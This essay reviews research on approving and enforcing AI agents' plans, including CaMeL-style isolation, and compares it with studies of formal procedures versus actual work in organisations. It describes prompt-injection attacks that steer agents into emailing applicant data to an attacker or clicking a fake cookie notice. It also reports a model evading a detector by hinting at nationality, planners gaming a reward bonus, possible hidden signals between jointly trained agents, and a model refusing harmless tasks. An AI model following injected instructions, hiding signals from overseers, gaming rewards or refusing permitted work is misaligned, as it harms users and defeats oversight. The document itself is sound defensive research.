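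An agent can also divide the work badly. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a run in which Kimi Code, a coding agent, assigned 17 subagents to investigate a program it had to rebuild, and none to write the code.

### Fixing the plan before reading outside data

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) uses isolation to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. One model sees only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the outside data but can't call tools, and ordinary software runs the program. The software also records where each piece of data came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026).

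Factored decomposition shows the question to the planner but not to the executors. CaMeL instead hides the data from the planner, so nothing the agent reads can change the plan, although the data can determine which of the plan's branches runs. A person could therefore approve the plan and know that the agent will take no action outside it.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that this guarantee can fail when several CaMeL agents work together, even when each agent follows its own plan. They asked a lead agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The lead agent's program summarised the records without showing them to its planner, then pasted the summary into a request to a notification agent. That agent's planner treated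 the whole request as coming from its user, so it included a step in its plan that emailed the data to the attacker.

The researchers prove that this can happen in any such system with more than one agent and an untrusted data source, as long as the agents can handle a broad enough range of requests. Factored decomposition has a similar weakness. The model copies earlier answers into later subquestions, so a hint or instruction in an answer could reach the next executor as part of its question.

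Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The lead agent might send the instruction "Send a direct message to the recipient with the provided content", with the name and content in variables that the receiving planner can't read. The software rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, though the current version can miss some indirect dependencies. Across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no isolation, 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

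Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured success on tasks with no attack. AssetOpsBench contains industrial maintenance tasks, and MultiAgentDojo contains office, banking and travel tasks:

| Model | AssetOpsBench, no isolation | AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, no isolation | MultiAgentDojo, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.9% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 79.5% | 86.6% | 66.0% |
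| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 48.2% | 78.4% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 50.9% | 76.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 26.8% | 27.8% | 7.2% |

The MultiAgentDojo figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 of the 97 tasks, because it refused the others, which were harmless. The researchers call the drop in task success modest for the strongest models. The drop is smaller for them than for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but each of the two strongest models lost about 20 points on one of the benchmarks. GPT-5.5 also resisted every attack in this test without isolation, so isolation considerably reduced its success with no measured gain in security, although stronger attacks might have got through.

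Most failures came from committing to a plan before seeing the data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that an extra action was needed, but the program had no branch for it. In other cases, a subagent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period, and the lead agent's program carried on because it had no check for this. An approver would see that every planned step had been completed, but the work would be based on the wrong data.

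### Planning without seeing the screen

The same approach is harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out every branch in advance, such as what to do if a cookie notice appears. At each branch, a separate model looks at the screen, and the agent follows one path or the other based on a yes-or-no check. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and about half of each plan went unused in a given run. Foerster and colleagues note that a person could inspect or approve such a plan before it runs, but few people would read one that long with care.

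On OSWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks, the small model UI-TARS succeeded on 24.4% of tasks without isolation and 29.0% with it, but the second figure is for up to three attempts. On the first attempt, the isolated version succeeded on about 22%, if both figures include the 30 tasks that the benchmark automatically counts as successes.

The paper reports that larger models retain up to 57% of their performance under isolation. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without isolation. It counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, the isolated version solved 28%. A user who can't tell which of the five attempts worked would get a rate closer to 28%.

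An attacker can also exploit a plan without changing it. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan included a step to deal with cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site without departing from the plan.

Limiting what the isolated model can return would block hints and instructions in ordinary text. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes an earlier defence that allows only yes-or-no answers, numbers, dates and choices from a fixed list. A false "yes" can still make the agent take the wrong branch, so the newer system accepts a restricted answer only after checking it against trusted evidence. The same restriction would suit the question about the two bands, where each executor needs to return only a year.

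### Training isolated parts together

Outcome reward could weaken isolation the same way it weakens plans. Training will encourage the final call to ignore the subanswers if it answers more accurately from memory. It will also encourage the planner to include the main question in the subtask if the executor does better when it knows that question.

Developers already train systems like this. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), a main agent sends subtasks to a subagent and receives its findings, and both learn during training. The main agent's reward at every step comes from its final output. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) also trains both roles together, but adjusts each subagent's credit based on how much its report contributed.

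Joint training can improve results. *HiMA-Ecom* (2025) trained a group of shopping assistants on the final response alone, and their success rate rose from 35.0% to 44.0%. *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026) found that training agents together worked better than training them one at a time, and credits this to the agents adapting to one another. That could mean that the planner learned to write clearer subtasks, or that the agents developed signals that a person reading their messages would miss. Success rates can't show which happened.

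No one seems to have trained isolated executors together on the final result and then tested whether the answer still depends on the subquestions. The closest evidence is the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a model trained on the final decision learned to hint at applicants' nationality even though a detector enforced a ban on mentioning it.

Some developers train only one part of the system. *E³-Orch* (2026) updates the planner and keeps the executors frozen, so the executors can't learn a private code. The planner could still learn to reveal the main question to the executors, or to create subtasks that serve no purpose. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes planners that created useless subagents because their reward included a bonus for working in parallel.

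An experiment could fill the gap by training the whole system on final answers and then replacing the trained executors with untrained copies. If accuracy barely changed, the subquestions and answers would probably still mean what they appear to mean. If it fell sharply, the trained executors might have become more skilled, or the parts might have come to rely on hidden signals. Paraphrasing the messages between the trained parts would help distinguish these explanations, because rewording should disrupt hidden signals much more than skill. The experimenter would also need to change some subanswers, both before and after training, to find out whether the final call had stopped using them.

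## What it costs to make executors follow the plan

Hiding the main task from executors usually lowered their accuracy. A system can also let the executor see everything but control the order of its work, using software that reads the plan, gives the executor one step at a time and determines what comes next. The effect on success depends on how often the plan is right, how well the executor would have done by itself, and what happens when a step fails.

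### Plans as advice

Oota and colleagues compared plans given as advice with plans built into the software, though nobody approved either kind. They used three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) and four benchmarks: simulated chores in ALFWorld, bug reports in SWE-bench Verified, and website tasks in WebArena and Mind2Web. In one condition, the model had no plan and picked one action at a time. In another, it wrote a plan first, then picked actions one at a time with the plan in its prompt. In the last, software ran the plan.

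A program checked whether each run under advice completed every planned step in order, ignoring extra actions in between. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark and model | All plans | Up to 3 steps | 4–5 steps | 6–7 steps | 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 21.5% | 91.7% | 49.6% | 4.8% | 0.0% |
| Mind2Web, DeepSeek | 44.6% | 73.3% | 39.2% | 31.2% | 10.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen | 23.5% | 47.9% | 22.3% | 13.6% | 5.9% |
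| WebArena, DeepSeek | 67.9% | 84.5% | 68.7% | 64.1% | 45.0% |

The paper's summary gives a range of 22 to 45% for the first three benchmarks, but Gemma's rate on SWE-bench Verified was below that range, at 12.1%. The WebArena rates ran from 42.2% to 67.9%. The paper attributes WebArena's higher rates to short plans, but DeepSeek kept to its plan more often on WebArena than on the other benchmarks at every plan length.

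Longer plans are preserved less often partly because one missed step fails the whole plan. If DeepSeek had an independent 81% chance of following each step on Mind2Web, it would preserve about 39% of plans with 4 or 5 steps, 25% with 6 or 7, and 15% with 8 to 10. The real figures are fairly close, so DeepSeek may have followed each step about as well in long plans as in short ones. The drop with length is much steeper on ALFWorld, where a limit of 24 actions per run may have cut off some of the longer plans.

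These percentages are rough. When two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, they agreed on only 71% (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 means chance agreement). The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

### Plans built into the software

Oota and colleagues built four versions of the software. The fixed version follows a complete plan and never changes it. The sequential version can revise the remaining steps after each one. The hierarchical version splits the task into subgoals and gives them to separate workers. The search version writes up to four competing plans, runs each from a fresh start, and has a language model pick the best run. DeepSeek's success rates were:

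| Benchmark | No plan | Advice | Fixed | Sequential | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% | 58.0% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 5.7% |

The paper's main claim is that built-in structure raised DeepSeek's success from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench Verified. The lower figures are for advice, and the higher ones are for whichever version turned out best on each benchmark. When DeepSeek chose a version for each task itself, it reached 72.1% on ALFWorld, 41.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 46.0% on WebArena, where advice did slightly better. Its choices worked no better than the same choices assigned to the tasks at random.

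The fixed version, in which software runs the plan, is the closest to carrying out an approved plan. With DeepSeek, it scored 7.6 percentage points higher than advice on ALFWorld and 1.2 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, but 10 points lower on WebArena. Across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, it beat advice in nine, tied in one and did worse in two. The largest gain was Gemma's on ALFWorld, from 15.3% to 51.5%. Gemma had a lot of room to improve there because it did very badly when it picked its own actions.

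The much larger gain from search could have come from making several attempts. To test this, the researchers ran DeepSeek three times without a plan and used the same judge to pick a run. This control scored 52.6% on ALFWorld, compared with 91.8% for search. Its score rose only to 60.0% when a task counted as solved if any of the three runs succeeded. Extra attempts therefore explain little of the gain on ALFWorld, and the competing plans apparently helped. On SWE-bench Verified, however, the control scored 41.0%, slightly above search and about 3 points below the hierarchical version.

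The hierarchical version has no such control. It generally made more model calls and used more tokens than advice did, so extra computation may explain part of its gain. But more computation didn't always lead to more success. On ALFWorld with DeepSeek and Qwen, search did better than the hierarchical version while using fewer tokens.

Search is also hard to combine with approval. A person would have to approve up to four plans, and the system would have to undo each attempt before starting the next. Undoing an attempt is easy in a simulated kitchen or a copy of a code repository, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

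### Keeping the order without finishing the plan

Oota and colleagues did not run their order check on the built-in versions, because the software enforces the order. But enforcing the order does not ensure that the plan gets finished. On SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek's hierarchical version completed an average of 2.0 of its 13.7 planned units and finished the whole plan in 0.5% of runs. It still fixed 44.2% of the bugs, so nearly all its successes came from runs that left part of the plan undone. The fixed version finished its plan in 1.0% of runs. With completion rates this low, an approver who had counted on a validation step at the end would usually not have got one.

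The sequential version completed 100% of its units on the same benchmark, but it can rewrite the plan containing those units as it goes.

### Strict and free execution in other studies

Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-and-Patch*, trained two planners and had the small model Qwen3-8B carry out their plans strictly in order. On ALFWorld, strict execution succeeded on 44.0% and 45.5% of tasks with the two planners, compared with 38.1% when Qwen3-8B acted without a plan. On TextCraft, a set of crafting puzzles, it succeeded on 63.0% and 66.0%, compared with 48.0%. The planners had trained on these kinds of task and the agent without a plan hadn't, so the gain may come from better plans rather than from following them strictly.

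On ALFWorld, the plan's format mattered more than this difference. When the researchers retrained the planners to write numbered prose steps instead of steps enclosed in markers, success rose by another 17.9 to 22.4 points with the same executor.

An executor can also fail to carry out a good plan. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026), an executor given human-written plans completed only 38.5% of them and succeeded on 36.4% of the tasks.

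*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) allowed some replanning. The agents looked up facts to answer questions such as whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. One version planned every lookup in advance and replanned only if a lookup failed. The other chose each lookup after seeing the last result. The two versions scored within 3 percentage points of each other in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set. Planning ahead used fewer input tokens in every combination, often by a factor of two to four.

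The exceptions favored full plans in some cases and step-by-step choices in others. On one set of database questions, Gemini-3-Flash scored 74.9% with a full plan and 57.7% without one, partly because it tended to repeat failed lookups when it chose them one at a time. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, Qwen3-235B scored 51.7% with a full plan and 61.5% without one. The researchers expect step-by-step choices to remain useful where the agent has to explore before it can plan.

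*RigorBench* (2026) reports that software enforcing planning and verification raised the quality of coding agents' results from 0.64 to 0.83. The same researchers designed both the software and the benchmark. Two other structured systems scored about the same as the unstructured agent on following a disciplined process, so adding structure doesn't reliably help, and much depends on the details of the system.

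### How often the plan has to be right

A simple calculation helps explain why strict execution helps in some cases and hurts in others. Suppose a correct plan succeeds 90% of the time when the executor follows it strictly, a wrong plan succeeds 20% of the time, and an executor free to ignore the plan succeeds 70% of the time. If a share $c$ of plans is correct, strict execution does better when

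$$0.9c + 0.2(1-c) > 0.7,$$

which means $c > 0.5/0.7$, or about 71%. If only 60% of plans are correct, strict execution succeeds 62% of the time and costs 8 percentage points.

With success rates $r$ for right plans, $w$ for wrong plans and $f$ for free execution, the break-even share is

$$c^* = \frac{f-w}{r-w}.$$

A better free executor raises this threshold. If free execution succeeds 80% of the time, about 86% of plans must be correct, and if it succeeds 90% of the time, strict execution can't do better. If free execution succeeds only 40% of the time, 29% is enough, which fits Gemma's large gain on ALFWorld. The pattern also suggests that strict execution will compare less well with free execution as executors improve, unless plans and their execution improve too.

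Real plans aren't simply right or wrong, and Liu and colleagues found cases in which a poor plan did more harm than none. But in the calculation, an approver can help by rejecting bad plans, which raises $c$. That may be difficult, because a plan that looks good may not be much more likely to work. On ALFWorld, Oota and colleagues had a language model score each plan before execution, and the scores barely predicted success (correlations of at most 0.18 in size). Most plans scored near the top of the scale, which would weaken any correlation, and a person who knows the task may judge better.

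### Permission to replan

Now suppose the executor follows the plan but may replace it after noticing that it is wrong. If it notices a share $d$ of wrong plans and then succeeds as often as a free executor, wrong plans succeed with probability

$$0.2(1-d) + 0.7d = 0.2 + 0.5d.$$

The break-even share then falls quickly:

| Wrong plans noticed | Success with a wrong plan | Share of plans that must be correct |
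|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 35% | 64% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 65% | 20% |

If 60% of plans are correct and the executor notices 60% of the wrong ones, overall success is 74%. That is 12 percentage points above strict execution and 4 above free execution.

The table's figures are too optimistic for two reasons. An executor may notice the problem only after it has done damage or used up its budget, which lowers its chance of recovery. It may also abandon correct plans. If it abandons 20% of them, success falls from 74% to just under 72%, and the advantage over free execution nearly disappears.

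A problem is easy to notice when a tool returns an error, and such errors triggered replanning in the question-answering study. It is much harder to notice when a lookup succeeds but returns the wrong company.

Kumar and colleagues tested a form of replanning that changes only the faulty part of a plan. After a failed run, a model marks the steps to replace, the planner writes new ones, and the executor starts again from the beginning. Reported success rose to about 60% on ALFWorld and to between 69% and 72% on TextCraft.

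A second attempt might explain much of this. The free agent got only one attempt per task in the study. With two independent attempts, it would succeed at least once on 62% of ALFWorld tasks and 73% of TextCraft tasks. The actual rates would be somewhat lower, because an agent that fails a hard task once tends to fail it again.

The ALFWorld figure also seems to assume help that a real system wouldn't have. The paper says the repairs relied on the record of the failed run, but the numbers match repairs where a judge could see a correct plan. For one planner, those repairs worked 28.4% of the time, and 44.0% plus 28.4% of the remaining 56.0% gives the reported 59.9%. Repairs based on the record alone worked 14.3% of the time, which would give about 52%.

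### Approving the new plan

Requiring approval for each new plan keeps the approver in control when the executor replans, but it takes time. In the controlled study of *Waypoint*, reviewing and revising a plan took 18.0 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 minutes in the coding agent's ordinary plan mode. The longer process produced more test cases and better records of what the agent had completed.

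In the example above, the executor notices 24 wrong plans in every 100 tasks. If each new plan takes 8.2 minutes to review, the approver spends about 3.3 hours and gets 12 more successes than under strict execution, or roughly 16 minutes per additional success. At 18.0 minutes per review, the total is 7.2 hours, or 36 minutes per additional success. That time is well spent if the task would take a person a day, but not if it would take ten minutes. Executors that abandon correct plans 20% of the time would add 12 more reviews and lower the success rate.

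These review times are for whole plans, and checking one changed step should take less time. This is a good reason to repair part of a plan and leave the rest of the text unchanged, as *Plan-and-Patch* does. The approver can then read only the change, but would still have to consider whether it affects later steps.

Requiring approvals also makes agents spend time waiting. Anthropic reports that business users of Claude Code's auto mode, which asks for fewer approvals, submit about 25% more code changes. That may be partly because more productive developers choose auto mode.

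Frequent approval requests also make people review each one less carefully. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people reviewing code written by agents approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The researchers think reduced effort is the more likely explanation, though some reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agent more.

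*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) therefore treats human attention as a limited budget. It contrasts a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, where the reviewer is likely to miss a malicious action late in the day. The paper's results come from modelling, not experiments with people, but the advice to ask for approval less often is sensible. An agent could make small repairs by itself and ask again only when a new plan would edit different files, use new permissions or drop a check.

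### When a lower success rate is worth accepting

Strict execution tends to improve performance when the executor is weak, the task is predictable and the plan is usually right. It tends to lower performance when a capable executor would learn something during the task that the planner couldn't have known. This may be why DeepSeek lost 10 points on WebArena, although Oota and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

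An approver may have reasons to accept such a loss. Suppose strict execution succeeds on 62 tasks in 100 and free execution on 70, but once in every 100 tasks the free executor also takes a seriously harmful action that the approved plan would have ruled out. Strict execution is then better if that one action does more harm than the eight extra successes do good. Deleting a production database would easily do that much harm.

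Companies have often made this choice. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 16 of the 20 systems studied in detail used workflows that people had laid out in advance, mainly because these were easier to control and oversee. One system always looks up a patient's insurance coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks, but the agent decides how to do each step. In a wider survey for the same study, 68% of deployed agents ran for fewer than 10 steps before a person had to intervene.

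Training on results strengthens the case for enforcing plans. Such training is most likely to erode plan-following where agents succeed more often when free to deviate, and an overseer who enforces plans only where this raises success would not enforce them there.

It can be enough to enforce part of a plan. For a coding agent, software could refuse to submit a patch until the planned tests have run, but let the agent search for the fault in any way. This would probably have much smaller drawbacks than fixing the order of every action, and it would protect the step the approver most needs.

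## Formal procedures and actual work in human organisations

Managers and regulators approve procedures for people too, who often work differently. Sociologists call a lasting gap between formal procedures and actual work "decoupling". They have studied it since the 1970s in schools, companies, hospitals and government agencies, with good evidence in some cases about what widened or closed the gap.

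### Why organisations keep rules that staff don't follow

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, proposed that organisations adopt departments, job descriptions and written rules partly because governments, courts, professions and the public regard them as proper. The standard explanation was that complex work needs coordination. They objected that this assumes people follow the rules, when field studies had often found that they didn't. A company with a recognised procedure for choosing staff looks responsible and can defend itself against a charge of negligence, whether or not the procedure picks better people. They call this acceptance legitimacy, and argue that it brings in money and helps an organisation survive.

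Rules adopted for this reason often fit the work badly. A bus company has to serve its required routes even when few people ride them, and a government curriculum may not suit the students in a particular class. Following such a rule strictly makes the work less efficient, but an organisation that openly drops it loses legitimacy. Organisations can avoid the choice by keeping the rule on paper and letting staff do the work as they see fit.

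This works only if nobody looks too closely, so managers delegate to professionals and inspect very little. Goals become "ambiguous or vacuous", much like the vague plans a model might write to earn an adherence bonus. Organisations also count things that are unlikely to embarrass them. In Meyer and Rowan's words, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Everyone assumes that everyone else is doing their job properly, which the paper calls a logic of confidence.

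Meyer and Rowan don't regard the decoupling of formal procedures from actual work as fraud. Staff who believe in the organisation coordinate informally, sometimes against the rules, and this may be the best way to get good work done under unsuitable procedures. Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. For example, checking what a school-leaver has learned is much harder than inspecting a car. The paper is theoretical, so it gives no estimate of how common these practices are.

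### Rules that people follow to no effect

Surgical teams may skip the checks on a hospital's safety checklist, or they may do every check and harm just as many patients. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call the first a gap between policy and practice and the second a gap between means and ends. They argue that demands for accountability have pushed organisations to follow their policies, and that the second gap is now more common and more harmful. Organisations add internal structures to monitor activities whose value is unclear, reform themselves constantly, and divert resources from their main goals.

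Their claim about which gap is more common is based on a review of existing research, not a count, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. The distinction is still useful because inspection can fix the first problem but make the second worse, for example by getting teams to complete more useless forms.

Both versions assume that whoever made the rule wanted it to work. Ramoglou, Ranadeva and Soobaroyen (2024), in *Do policymakers mean what they say?*, question this. If a regulator mainly wants to be seen to act, a company that complies only on paper gives the regulator what it wants. Some users who approve an agent's plan without reading it may be in a similar position to that regulator.

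### Share buybacks that companies announced and didn't finish

Decoupling is usually hard to measure, but share buybacks are an exception. In a buyback, a company buys its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders. The board approves a written plan that gives the reasons for the buyback and a number of shares to buy, and the company announces it. Anyone who can find out how many shares the company then bought can compare that number with the plan.

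*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) compared the share buyback plans of 412 large and medium-sized US companies with the shares they actually bought. In the late 1980s, investors were pressing managers to show that they served shareholders, and buyback plans became a popular response. The companies adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each of the five years after a plan's adoption, Westphal and Zajac divided the shares the company bought by the shares it could have bought under the plan that year. The average was 9%. A company that bought 9% of the remaining shares every year would have bought about 38% of the total after five years.

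Westphal and Zajac expected chief executives to prefer keeping the cash, so they predicted that companies would buy back less stock where the chief executive had more power over the board. Their index of power combined the chief executive's length of service relative to the directors', the share of directors appointed after the chief executive took over, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. They also predicted that companies would learn from one another through shared directors.

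The results supported both predictions. Companies with powerful chief executives bought fewer of the shares, and so did companies whose directors sat on the boards of other firms that had left their buybacks unfinished. Many companies had also adopted long-term incentive plans that were supposed to tie executives' pay to performance, but 54% of those plans never granted any shares. Companies that had left such a plan unused also went on to buy fewer shares under their buyback plans.

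Westphal and Zajac say these political factors strongly predict decoupling, but the effects in their main model are small. A one-unit increase in the power index, about one standard deviation, lowered the yearly rate by 0.4 percentage points from an average of 9%. Having links with firms that had bought no shares, rather than firms that had bought every share, lowered it by 2 points. The study is decent evidence that power and the example of other firms have some effect, but most of the variation must have other causes.

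A bigger problem is that an unfinished buyback doesn't necessarily break the plan. Simkovic (2007) points out in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases* that the announcement gives a company the option to buy shares but doesn't commit it to buying any. In that respect a buyback plan is more like a spending limit than a list of steps. A company may hold off because its share price has risen or it needs the cash, and shareholders might well agree with that decision.

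Other studies also find that many firms don't complete their buyback programmes. Simkovic cites one in which 43% of firms bought fewer shares than announced within three years, and another in which 27% bought none within four years. In SMU's *Why Do Some Firms Announce Stock Buybacks But Not Follow Through?* (2015), 24% of a sample of 7,602 firms bought nothing in the fiscal year of the announcement, although some may have announced late in the year. Finance executives surveyed for Baker, Veit and Powell's *Stock Repurchases And False Signals* said that buying less than announced was common practice. Deliberately announcing more than the company expects to buy is illegal, but intent is hard to prove.

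Investors apparently did little to discourage companies from announcing buybacks they didn't carry out. Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008) summarises a later study by Zajac and Westphal of 860 buyback plans announced from 1980 to 1994. Over that period, share prices responded more and more positively to announcements, even as companies carried out less of what they announced. Zajac and Westphal attribute this to a growing belief that buybacks discipline managers. A company could get much of the share price benefit on the day it announced a plan.

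Disclosure seems to have led companies to complete more of the share buybacks they announced. From December 2003, US regulators required companies to report in their quarterly statements how many shares they had bought each month, but didn't require them to buy any. Simkovic followed 365 buyback programmes announced in 2004 and found that companies had completed 80.3% of the average programme after 20 months, compared with 62.6% in earlier research.

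The rule applied to every public company at once, so the comparison has no control group. The earlier studies also either estimated purchases or used figures that companies had volunteered. If companies with good records were more willing to share them, the older figure is too high and the true improvement was larger. Simkovic considered and rejected other explanations, but a difference in market conditions is hard to rule out with a single year of announcements.

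### Surgical checklists, on paper and on video

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through one set of items before the anaesthetic, another before the first cut, and a third before the patient leaves the operating room. Someone then records that the team did so, and researchers can compare that record with what happened.

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared formal procedure with actual work at a Copenhagen hospital, using video and sound recordings of 45 gynaecological operations. A nurse ticked off the checklist's 28 items on a computer. The researchers counted an item as done only if someone in the room said it aloud at the right time.

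| Part of the checklist | Items | Done, according to the record | Done, according to the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | 15 | 80% | 40% |
| Before the first cut | 8 | 95% | 47% |
| Before leaving the room | 5 | 92% | 57% |
| Whole checklist | 28 | 89% | 47% |

The video score gave no credit for silent checks, such as a nurse reading the consent form without speaking, so staff probably checked more than 47% of the items in some form. But the checklist is also meant to make the whole team hear the information, which a silent check doesn't do. Everyone in the room had agreed to be recorded, which may have made them more careful than usual.

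Some entries are hard to explain as checks done silently. Nine operations had no final review, yet the records showed one in 93% of operations, or about 42 of the 45, so at least six of the recorded reviews didn't happen when they should have. In 31 operations, the nurse had ticked nearly everything in the first part, and 12 of its 15 items were ticked every time. That looks more like habit than a record of separate checks.

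This was one operating room in one hospital, but studies elsewhere had similar findings. Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital and blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. Hospitals in Colorado reported that using the checklist was standard practice, but Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015), in *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, used trained observers to watch 854 operations in ten hospitals and found that compliance fell short.

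### The Ontario study

These gaps affect what people can conclude about whether the checklist works. An early trial in eight hospitals around the world reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after the hospitals introduced it. Ontario then required its hospitals to adopt the checklist, and a 2014 study by David Urbach and colleagues compared three-month periods before and after adoption at 101 of them. Deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%, and chance could explain both changes.

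The hospitals had reported very high compliance, so it appeared that people had followed the rule and it had no effect. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety researcher, replied in an editorial that the surgical teams had probably not really used the checklist. He thought that using it properly takes training and time, which a government deadline doesn't provide. If he was right, practice in Ontario didn't match policy, and the results are weak evidence about whether the checklist itself works.

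The figures fit either reading. The odds ratio for death was 0.91, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, which rules out a benefit as large as the one in the eight-hospital trial but not a smaller, useful one. If proper use reduces deaths by 18% and half the teams used the checklist properly, deaths would fall by 9% overall, which is about what happened. They could also have fallen that much through luck or because surgery was improving anyway.

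Leape's explanation is plausible given what observers have found since. Fridrich, Imhof and Schwappach (2022), in *Compliance with the surgical safety checklist in Switzerland*, likewise think that infrequent or careless use probably limits the benefit. But a supporter of the checklist could explain away any disappointing result by saying that people didn't use it properly. Settling the question in Ontario would have required observers in a sample of operating rooms, but the study had only hospital data.

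### Practical drift

People can also move away from procedures gradually, without anyone deciding to ignore a rule. Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became an organisational scholar, described such a case in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people on board. Snook found that several groups had each departed slightly from the written procedures over the years, and that these departures happened to combine that day. He found no single gross failure that explained the shootdown.

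The rules required, for example, that fighters sweep the zone before any other aircraft entered, but helicopters had long been going in earlier. Helicopter crews also stayed on a radio frequency that the fighters in the zone weren't using. Each practice made sense to the people doing it and had caused no trouble. But the fighter pilots still assumed everyone else was following the original rules, so they didn't expect to find friendly helicopters in the zone.

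People who design a procedure for a whole organisation have to allow for rare and dangerous conditions. The people who carry it out mostly meet ordinary conditions, in which the extra steps waste time. They drop some of these steps, nothing goes wrong, and the shorter version becomes the normal way to work, a process Snook calls practical drift.

Experience can mislead workers about whether a check is useful. Suppose, as an invented example, that a check takes five minutes per shift and matters in one shift out of 10,000. Someone who works 250 shifts a year for ten years would save over 200 hours by skipping it, and has a 78% chance of never meeting the condition it was meant for. An organisation with 400 such workers would meet that condition about 100 times in the same decade. Most of the workers could easily, but wrongly, conclude from experience that the check is pointless.

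Drift and deliberate evasion can produce the same gap between formal procedure and actual work. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. When local units responded without coordination from the centre, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes emerged unintentionally.

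### Departure as competence

Lucy Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) gives the main argument for not treating every departure from a plan as a failure. In Suchman's example, a canoeist may study the rapids and plan a route, but once in the water they respond to the current with whatever skill they have. The plan could not have specified each stroke, but it was still useful because it put them in a good position to use that skill.

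Suchman calls plans resources for action. Her evidence came from watching people try to use a photocopier with a built-in help system, which compared their button presses with a plan for the job. The system couldn't see or hear the users, so when they misunderstood an instruction but pressed a button that happened to fit the plan, it continued as if nothing was wrong. Button presses that matched the plan therefore didn't show that users understood what they were doing.

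Industrial disputes support this view. Workers who want to disrupt an employer without striking can "work to rule", following every regulation exactly, and output falls. Ordinary production must therefore depend on people using their judgement about the rules, which is much the same as Meyer and Rowan's informal coordination.

Suchman and Snook can both be right, because they discuss different kinds of step. A canoeist can see the current, and can decide how to handle it better on the water than when planning beforehand. The helicopter crews couldn't see what the fighter pilots had been told to expect. Local judgement deserves a lot of trust when the person doing the work can observe what the step is meant to deal with, but much less when the step guards against something rare or out of sight, as many items on a surgical checklist do.

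### How rules become binding again

Sometimes a rule adopted for show starts to govern the actual work, which researchers call recoupling. In 2010, András Tilcsik described a case from a government agency in a post-communist country. The agency adopted a formal procedure for allocating money, but its long-serving officials disliked the thinking behind it and mostly kept using their own discretion. To keep up appearances, the agency hired people who knew how to run the procedure. These recruits believed in it, and as they grew in number and influence, they began actually using it to allocate the money.

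Tim Hallett's study of an American elementary school, also published in 2010, describes a faster and more painful change. Teachers there were used to running their classrooms with little interference, despite the official language of accountability. A new principal took that language literally and began to monitor their work closely. The rules began to constrain teachers, but they also lost routines they had relied on, which led to distress and open conflict. This gives some support to Meyer and Rowan's view that the gap between formal rules and actual work had been useful.

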